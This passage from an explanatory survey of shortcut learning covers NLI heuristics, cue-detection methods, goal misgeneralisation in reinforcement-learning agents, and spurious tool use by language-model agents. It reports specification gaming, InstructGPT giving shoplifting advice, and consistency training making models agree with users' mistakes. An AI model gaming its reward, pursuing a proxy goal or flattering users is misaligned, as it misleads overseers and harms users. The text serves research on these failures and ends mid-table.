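Training on the usual data does little to discourage these shortcuts. MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, and in 2,419 of them (0.6%) every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in 2,158 of these pairs, leaving 261 exceptions. If the test set has the same mix, a network that got every such exception wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. A network can also fit 133 of the 261 exceptions with another shortcut, which is to answer "contradiction" whenever the premise contains a negation and the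 hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care".

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. The hypothesis follows in exactly half of the pairs, so exceptions to the rule are as common as cases that fit it. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions, so unfamiliar words could not explain a failure.

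They trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in order, SPINN also receives each sentence's grammatical structure, and BERT is the pretrained transformer that Zhang and colleagues later used for logic puzzles. All four scored at least 93% on each part of HANS where the hypothesis follows from the premise. The last three columns of the table give their accuracy on the parts where it doesn't follow, where random guessing would score 50%.

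| Model | MultiNLI test | Shared words | Shared sequence | Shared phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT was almost always right on one half of HANS and wrong on the other, so its average over all six parts was about 55%. Guessing would produce a similar average, but the errors would be split evenly between the halves.

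The sentences were also harder than usual for people. Paid online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% in an earlier study of MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%). Difficult wording can explain their lower score, but not why BERT's errors were almost all in one of these two groups.

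BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, because another researcher had found that it did well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues conclude that the examples in MultiNLI had not made clear how this knowledge applies to inference.

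### Adding the missing examples

To test this, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored 100%, after rounding, on every part of HANS, and its MultiNLI accuracy hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

BERT might have learned only the templates, so the researchers repeated the experiment five times, each time training without six of the 30 templates and then testing on those six. Some of the improvement carried over. Accuracy on pairs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors" and "The artists saw the authors" rose from 8% to 84%, although BERT had seen no such pairs in training.

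In another case, the extra data taught BERT a new shortcut. BERT had originally classified every pair correctly when a passive premise implied an active hypothesis, as "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors". Its accuracy on these pairs fell to 0% when the added data included passive premises only in pairs where the hypothesis didn't follow. The researchers suggest that BERT had learned to treat every passive premise as a sign that the hypothesis doesn't follow.

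They also tested on a separate set of sentences that compare two things, a construction absent from HANS. When the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, the added pairs raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

### Guessing from one sentence alone

In some datasets, a model can often predict the label without comparing the sentences. In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Poliak and colleagues, trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. According to McCoy and colleagues, these classifiers did far better than chance. A hypothesis alone doesn't determine whether it follows from an unseen premise, so the advantage must come from how people wrote the hypotheses. For example, the word "not" is common in hypotheses labelled "contradiction".

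Such one-sentence baselines reveal a flaw in the data, but they do not show that a model given both sentences ignores one of them. Srikanth and Rudinger put this objection in the title of a 2022 paper, *Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*. Researchers have to test a particular model to find out whether it uses a cue.

### From a pattern in the data to a cue in the model

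*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for surface patterns and the test of whether a model uses them. The method first gives the language model GPT-4o batches of training examples without their labels, and GPT-4o proposes patterns. Each proposal includes a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. Running the code gives an exact count of how often each pattern occurs with each label.

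For MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the method kept ten that were linked to a label both in the data used to find them and in held-out data. It measures the link with an odds ratio. A negation word appeared in 31.6% of the hypotheses labelled "contradiction" and, by the paper's figures, in about 14% of the others, so

odds ratio = (0.316 / 0.684) / (0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 2.8.

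The paper's more exact figure is 2.86. A value of 1 would mean no link.

The next step tests the classifier. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still fits. If y is the label that the pattern predicts, the effect on the classifier is the average of

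Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text).

The method counts a pattern as a cue the model uses if this average is below −3 percentage points and statistically significant. In one example, a premise about temples in Nepal contained the word "all" twice, and the hypothesis denied its main claim using "neither" and "no one". The rewritten hypothesis denied the same claim using "cannot" and "unknown", so the label was still "contradiction". A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

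Ravuru and Srivastava applied the test to two models from the late 2010s, BERT and RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but had more extensive pretraining. The table shows five of the ten patterns.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Average change in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | both |
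| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

The test confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The strongest link in the data was not among them, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a high odds ratio does not guarantee that a model uses the pattern. The general point is sound, but this example supports it only weakly. The link's average change of 7.4 points was close to the 7.9 for negation, but it missed significance with only 27 distinct edited examples. The researchers calculated that a test that small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

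Part of the 15-point drop for shared words may come from odd phrasing, because removing most of the words that two sentences have in common requires heavy rewriting. Where several patterns occurred in the same text, GPT-4o removed them together. The researchers acknowledge that Δp measures the effect of the whole edit, so it gives only an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

As a check, they ran the method on film reviews, where it found strong links between labels and words such as "stupid" and "superb". Rewriting the reviews to express the same opinion without those words changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average, and the test confirmed none of the patterns. So the method does not automatically confirm every pattern that correlates with the label, although this check used only one training run.

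The method's results are harder to interpret for CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments. Seven of its ten patterns concerned religion, race, sexual orientation or social issues such as racism and sexism. Removing them lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 43 to 52 percentage points. Removing insults such as "idiot" caused the largest drop, about 67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava list insults among the spurious patterns, but an insult is arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, much as "superb" is part of what makes a review positive. The edits show that the classifier responds to insults, but people must still judge whether it should.

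### Using the patterns to repair the model

The same lines of code can sort training examples into groups, so people don't have to label them. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups to retrain the last layer, a method Kirichenko and colleagues had applied to Waterbirds. On CivilComments, BERT's accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by identity and toxicity, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% on the worst group with human group labels.

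Retraining only the last layer did not help with MultiNLI. The researchers think the patterns there are spread over all three labels in a way that a new last layer can't correct. A method called a product of experts worked better. A small model first predicts the label using only which patterns are present, and the main model then learns what the small model fails to predict. A weighted version raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered its MultiNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

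The results depended heavily on the random seed. In three runs of the unweighted version, accuracy on pairs that share words but whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise was 37%, 51% and 75%. MultiNLI accuracy in the same runs had a standard deviation of only 0.31 points.

UNMASK can find only cues that someone could write as a short check on the text, which leaves out many cues based on topic and style. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) covers a kind of cue that would be difficult to write this way: spurious correlations between syntax (the grammatical pattern of a sentence) and domain (its subject area). Suppose most geography questions in the training data had one grammatical form and most medical questions had another. A model could then choose a type of answer from the form alone. A tester could look for this by keeping the form and replacing the words with ones from another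 subject, or by keeping the subject and changing the form.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training a model to answer more consistently helps when a cue makes its answers unreliable. They deliberately created a shortcut by training open-weight language models to judge restaurant reviews, using data in which mentions of the restaurant's ambiance coincided with sentiment scores of 3 or 4. They reversed that link in the test reviews. The models had between 7 and 70 billion weights and included Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

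They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, none of which requires correct labels. Five train the model on its own answers. For example, one uses the most confident of three answers, and another uses the model's revision of its first draft. The other two use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give the same answer to both, and activation consistency training (ACT) makes its internal activity similar for both.

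Consistency training had no systematic effect on the restaurant shortcut. Models relied on it less in about half of the 173 runs, and as much or more in the rest. The average change was less than 4 percentage points for each of the five methods that use the model's own answers.

The two paired-prompt methods produced larger changes, in opposite directions. BCT reduced the error rate by an average of 13.2 points and lowered it in 14 of 20 runs, while ACT raised it by 9.5 points and lowered it in only 6 runs. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 happens by chance about 12% of the time, so neither result is strong evidence of an effect.

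This fits how the methods work, since a model that always associates ambiance with a certain score is already consistent, and its own answers contain no information about the reversed link. Consistency training can still cause harm despite having no average effect here, because the same methods made models more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Africa and Mani also caution that deliberately created flaws may not behave like natural ones.

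### Whether larger models have outgrown such cues

Evidence from the past year is mixed on whether current language models still rely on these shortcuts after training on far more text than BERT did. The experiments that isolate a cue mostly use small or older models.

HANS is no longer conclusive for recent models, because their high scores could reflect familiarity with the test. McCoy and colleagues published its data and templates in 2019, and their retraining experiment showed that a model trained on examples made from the templates can score 100% without having seen any of the test pairs. Clarke and colleagues suspected the same kind of familiarity in their tests of causal reasoning.

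Better pretraining helps with some cues. The table compares BERT and RoBERTa, which Ravuru and Srivastava trained and tested in 2026. The two models are about the same size, so the comparison mainly shows the effect of pretraining. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, all pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Shared words, hypothesis doesn't follow | 9.5% | 80.5% |
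| Shared sequence, hypothesis doesn't follow | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Shared phrase, hypothesis doesn't follow | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.0% | 55.7% |

RoBERTa largely overcame the shortcut based on shared words but still did worse than guessing on the other two shortcuts. On toxic comments, its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower than BERT's.

In 2025, Roy and colleagues tested larger models on logic puzzles in which meaningless strings replaced the adjectives. The change did not affect GPT-5's performance but hurt Claude Opus 4.1's. Claude's drop is not clear evidence of a shortcut, because the replacement makes the text harder to read as well as removing familiar words.

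Swapping one ordinary word for another avoids most of this difficulty. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from 2024, hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had a particular disease. They asked each question twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender. They tested 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. The share of cases in which the answer changed ranged from 9.7% to 53.5%, with the highest rate for hypertension. For diabetes it was 35.1%.

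When two answers about the same summary differ, at least one is wrong, so an inconsistency of 53.5% means that at least 26.7% of the answers about hypertension were wrong. The gender cue is the most likely cause, because the wording was equally difficult both times and a memorised answer would not change with the patient's gender. However, the gender word changed only in the question. Summaries often call the patient "he" or "she", so the question and the summary may sometimes have conflicted.

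This evidence comes from one fairly small model. Sakib and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of GPT-4, which was a leading model when it came out in 2023 but is now several generations old. In 37% of cases, changing only the patient's gender or race affected whether GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first.

Telling Llama to rely only on clinical findings increased its total errors by 126. The instruction corrected 12.9% of its wrong answers and made only 2.8% of its right answers wrong, but it had far more right answers to begin with. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7% of the wrong answers and made 47.5% of the right ones wrong. The researchers counted unusable replies as wrong, so some of the new errors may be due to formatting.

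Their own method adjusts the answer using the model's internal activity. It estimates how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" at each layer, then compares an early layer with the last one. If both favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough, the method pushes the output towards that answer. If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes towards "no". Otherwise it leaves the answer alone. This corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. It also reduced the inconsistency for hypertension from 53.5% to 38.0%, although the method has no information about which cue is misleading the model.

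## Agents: acting on a cue that usually goes with reward

An agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it observes next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number called a reward when it achieves something the designers want. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. The agent's decision rule, which maps observations to actions, is called its policy, and the total reward from one attempt is called the return. Because nobody marks individual actions as right or wrong, training reinforces a policy that reaches the reward by following a cue just as much as one that follows the intended rule.

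### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which were too varied for a memorised sequence of moves to work.

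In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it lay in a random accessible place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that chose at random among moves that ran or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, a reader could take 59% as a sign that the agent looks for coins but often fails to reach them. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava, which would let it travel further and touch more coins by accident. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with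 the coin in view behind it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also reproduced the result in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and their agent earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it completely would, so the coin may have affected them slightly.

The agent would behave this way if it had learned either to move right or to move to the wall where the coin used to be. To distinguish these shortcuts, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which fits the shortcut of moving right.

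Training also produced a critic, a second output that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the same training produced two different wrong rules, one for choosing actions and one for predicting reward.

### How many exceptions training needs

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

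Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour in a share α of the training levels. A policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so

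loss in average training return ≤ α.

If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the wrong policy. This is the reinforcement-learning version of the earlier result that a classifier's error equals the probability of the disagreement region. The argument shows only that the failure is possible, so the researchers also trained agents on three small maze games. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour until about 10% of the levels separated the proxy from the intended goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough for every game.

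Their remedy is to train more on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between the best possible return and its own. This resembles the group DRO method used on Waterbirds, but nobody has to list the groups. Choosing levels by regret instead of by low return also keeps training from concentrating on levels that no agent could solve.

The strongest version prevented the failure in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 original levels distinguished the two goals. However, it calculated the best possible return exactly, which is rarely feasible outside such small games. One version that estimated this return from the agent's best attempts did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game. If none of the original levels distinguish the two goals, the method works only if it can create levels that do.

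### Competence put to the wrong use

When a shortcut fails, a classifier gives a wrong answer, but an agent can carry out a long series of skilful actions that lead to the wrong place. The maze agent, for example, found its way through unfamiliar mazes to the top right corner when the cheese was somewhere else. During training, going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same return, so a rising return showed that the agent was becoming more capable, but not which of the two it had learned.

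Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. In an example from Shah, Varma and colleagues, goal misgeneralisation lowered the agent's score more than a failure of capability did. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. In training, it often had a partner that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost little reward. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. It scored far below a policy that moved at random, even though it could observe its rewards. The agent came from an earlier project whose researchers had not been trying to produce this failure.

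The cue can also be a step towards the reward. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, each chest needed a key, and agents earned rewards for opening chests but not for picking up keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

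### Whether the agent has a goal

Saying that these agents have "goals" may overstate what the experiments show. The CoinRun agent can be described more simply as a policy that moves right and avoids hazards, because moving right went with reward in training. This description explains the results with the permeable wall and the repeated jumping without referring to what the agent wants. The keys-and-chests agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display, which looks more like a response to the appearance of keys than a plan for using them.

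Shah, Varma and colleagues avoid part of the objection by defining goals in terms of behaviour. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if the agent has no internal representation of the goal or desire to pursue it. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. The definition also covers classifiers, and they describe the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues as having the misgeneralised goal of detecting the hospital, although calling this a "goal" adds little to calling it a "shortcut".

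Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test, which compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were seeking some reward with how probable it would be if it were following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong location came from a reward-seeker, and 0.07 for a path that simulated a loss of capability. But the researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

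Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and the answer depends on which goals the observer considers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that experiments can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. Language-model agents are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions.

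Describing an agent as having a "goal" can still help predict its behavior, even though these arguments weaken claims about what it really wants. The maze agent has to change direction to reach the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze, so "it goes to the corner" predicts its path better than a short list of reactions would. In CoinRun, "it moves right" predicts nearly all the behavior the researchers observed, so the simpler description is enough.

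### A wrong rule despite a correct reward

Agents can also fail because the reward is faulty. An agent can score highly by doing something that designers rewarded but did not want, which researchers call specification gaming. In CoinRun, the reward was correctly given for reaching the coin, but in the training levels agents could reach it either by looking for it or by moving right.

Scoring the unwanted behaviour with the original reward can distinguish the two failures. An agent that exploits a faulty reward still scores highly, while an agent waiting at the wall with the coin behind it scores zero. Fixing the first failure requires correcting the reward, whereas the CoinRun agent needed different training levels with the same reward.

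It is sometimes unclear which failure occurred. InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest that its training questions were mostly innocent, which would have left open whether it should answer harmful ones. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault.

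### Searching the web because of a label

Language-model agents can learn a similar shortcut when choosing tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 maths problems, for which running code helps. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

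In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions. The cue was either a made-up source label ("WEB_INDEX_742"), the tag "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. None of these affects whether a question needs a search. The researchers then gave the trained model maths problems with and without the cue and measured

effect of the cue = search rate with the cue − search rate without it.

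The table gives search rates on new problems from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems not used in training.

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Source label | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |

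The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points. When the researchers trained the model without any cue, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

Accuracy scores can fail to reveal this behaviour. With the source label, the model searched on 40.1% of the GSM8K problems, yet its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.4% without the label. It could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem. The answer-format cue lowered GSM8K accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. Before training, the same cue had lowered it by only one point.

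A perfect correlation was not always enough to create the shortcut. When the researchers added programming cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems, the model did not become clearly more likely to run Python on factual questions. They attribute this to competence, because accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training while accuracy on maths problems hardly changed. Competence here must mean skill with the tool, since the model could already solve about 90% of the GSM8K problems before training. Another possibility is that training reinforced searching more than running code.

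The cue's meaning also mattered. Programming cues added to the factual questions raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, although they were paired with searching as reliably as the source label had been. The model probably already associated words like "reference" with looking things up.

The researchers also varied how reliably the answer-format cue went with factual questions. At 80% reliability, the cue raised the search rate on DeepMath by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. They trained only one model per condition, for 30 steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

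As a remedy, they charged the model for unnecessary tool calls:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls.

Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, classified each call as necessary or unnecessary. A correct answer with two unnecessary searches therefore received no more reward than a wrong answer with none. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the misleading cue. It reduced the search rate on maths problems to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. With the cue present, accuracy was higher than after training without cues in five of six comparisons and 3.8 points lower in the other. The researchers report these results only for maths problems, where searching is unnecessary, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would also have had a low search rate.

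This case is closer to a faulty reward than CoinRun is, because the original reward judged the answers correctly but did not penalize needless searches. Those searches lowered the model's reward only when they led to wrong answers, just as the CoinRun agent lost reward when it missed the coin.

### Shortcuts from stored memories

An agent can also pick up a misleading cue without any change to its weights. Many language-model agents store records of earlier tasks and retrieve those that seem relevant to a new one. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives the example of a household agent whose stored records of heating food mention a microwave. A new heating task leads the agent to retrieve those records, and it also makes going to the microwave correct. If the agent goes to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one, it will make mistakes on other tasks.

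The paper tested four memory systems on questions chosen to trigger such errors. In a simulated household, Qwen3.6-27B completed 51.9% of the ordinary tasks without memory and 86.2% with a system called AriGraph. But its reasoning also relied on misleading patterns more often with AriGraph. Depending on the kind of pattern, this happened in 7% to 16% of cases without memory and 46% to 77% with AriGraph. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in normal use.

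Stored shortcuts can also reinforce themselves, because the agent's actions become part of the records it retrieves later. The paper's remedy removes the part of each record's numerical representation that reflects only the shared context, and ranks a record lower if its apparent relevance depends on that context. With this remedy, agents relied less on the misleading patterns and performed as well or better on ordinary tasks.

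## Why one accuracy figure hides a wrong rule, and which tests reveal it

Even a large test can fail to expose a wrong rule if it contains few or none of the inputs the rule gets wrong. The rarer those inputs are, the larger the test has to be to expose the rule.

### How many examples it takes

Suppose each randomly drawn test example has probability p of falling in the disagreement region, where the learned and intended rules give different answers. The probability that N independent examples all miss the region is

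(1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.0001 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.905, so the network has about a 90% chance of finishing the test without a single error caused by the wrong rule. For a 95% chance of at least one such error, (1 − p)^N must be no more than 0.05, which requires

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

or about 30,000 examples.

A tester could easily dismiss one error in 30,000 as a chance mistake, especially since real networks also make unrelated errors. If this network also got 1% of all other inputs wrong, the wrong rule would lower its expected accuracy only from 99% to 98.99%. Even on a test of a million examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 0.01 percentage points, as large as the drop.

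By the same calculation, a network that makes no errors on N random examples has an error rate below about 3/N on the distribution they were drawn from, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 examples, this limit is 0.3%, which is 30 times the size of the region above.

If the test distribution never produces an input from the region, p is zero and (1 − p)^N equals 1 for every N. More examples from the same distribution can't reveal the wrong rule, as with the stars and moons or the CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the end.

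Inputs from the disagreement region may also become more common once the network is in use. If their share of all inputs rises from p to q, the wrong rule's error rate also rises from p to q. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.2, a network that made an error on one input in 10,000 now makes an error on one in five.

### Asking three times

Two networks with the same accuracy can make very different kinds of errors. Suppose one network makes a random slip on 1.35% of attempts, and another always fails on the same 1.35% of sums, like the idealised addition rule that loses long carries. A user asks each network three times and takes the majority answer. The network with random slips has no correct majority only if at least two attempts fail, which happens with probability

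3 × 0.0135² × 0.9865 + 0.0135³ ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The other network gives the same wrong answer three times, so its error rate stays at 1.35%. Agreement between attempts shows that an answer is stable, but not that it is correct.

Separately trained networks fall between these extremes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and two copies gave different answers on 16.0% of the images. If their errors had been independent, exactly one of the two would have been right on 2 × 0.759 × 0.241 = 36.6% of the images, so they would have disagreed at least that often. Because they disagreed on only 16.0%, both must have been wrong on at least 24.1 − 16.0/2 = 16.1% of the images. So when one copy was wrong, the other was also wrong at least two thirds of the time.

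Shared errors do not prove that the copies learned the same wrong rule, because a blurred or mislabelled picture could cause an error in any of them. But shared errors do limit how many mistakes a majority vote can correct. Shah's ensembles had the same problem when every member learned the same simple feature.

### Equally accurate networks that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on the usual test. Which model it returns depends on details such as the random seed, and the models may behave differently on other inputs.

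They illustrate this with an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the duration of an infection D. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days and β = 0.7 per day with D = 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but by the model's standard formula, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and 4.5% with the second. The researchers showed that the initial guess for D influenced which pair of values the fitting procedure returned.

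The copies of ResNet-50 show the same effect. The researchers tested them on strongly distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. They also tested 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier with much more pretraining. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
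|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ImageNet showed no clear correlation with its accuracy on the distorted images, so a developer who picked the copy with the best ImageNet score would have had little reason to expect it to do best on pixelated images. BiT was much more accurate, but its copies still varied.

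Language models that score almost the same on a standard test can differ in how strongly they associate occupations with gender. Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. They then compared, for example, how similar each version rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". On the standard test, every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. But the correlation between each version's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

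Retraining the model with several random seeds can help explain a failure. If some copies fail a stress test and others pass, the training data did not determine which rule the model learned. If they all fail in the same way, something in the data or the training method probably favours the wrong rule, as in the skin-lesion dataset where surgical ink helped predict the diagnosis. Comparing copies can't expose a shortcut they all share unless the test includes inputs where the shortcut fails.

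### When the shifted test is also an average

Developers often try to find such inputs by testing on data from a new source, but they usually summarise the result as one accuracy figure too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, reported that this figure can often be predicted from accuracy on the usual test. They trained more than 3,000 models of many types and compared their accuracy on the usual test and a shifted one. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the results often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected version of it, and for 98.4% with satellite images from later years. Models usually did worse on the shifted test, but those that did better on the usual test also did better on the shifted one.

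Some researchers took this as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a shortcut that raises accuracy on the usual test and lowers it on the shifted test should make the line slope downwards. But Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. When detecting tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on the usual test scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

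Their results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. The line describes models whose accuracy varies widely, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on the usual test. A line that predicts large differences between models well can still be of little use for predicting small ones.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that models with higher accuracy on the usual test can also have higher accuracy on the shifted test as a whole, but lower accuracy on part of it. Suppose model A scores 90% on the usual test and model B scores 80%. On one part of the shifted test, which contains 77% of the images, A scores 70% and B scores 72%. On the rest, A scores 95% and B scores 75%. Weighted by the size of each part, A's average is 75.8% and B's is 72.7%. A looks better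 overall, although it does worse on the part that contains most of the images.

To look for such parts in real data, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for S examples on which higher usual accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Trying every possible selection would take too long, so they gave each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusted the weights to minimise

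correlation + λ × (S − sum of weights)².

The correlation is between the models' accuracy on the usual test and their accuracy on the selected examples. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the number of selected examples close to S. The table shows the largest selections with a clearly negative correlation, which the researchers define as −0.3 or lower.

| Shifted test | Examples | Largest such selection | Share |
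|---|---|---|---|
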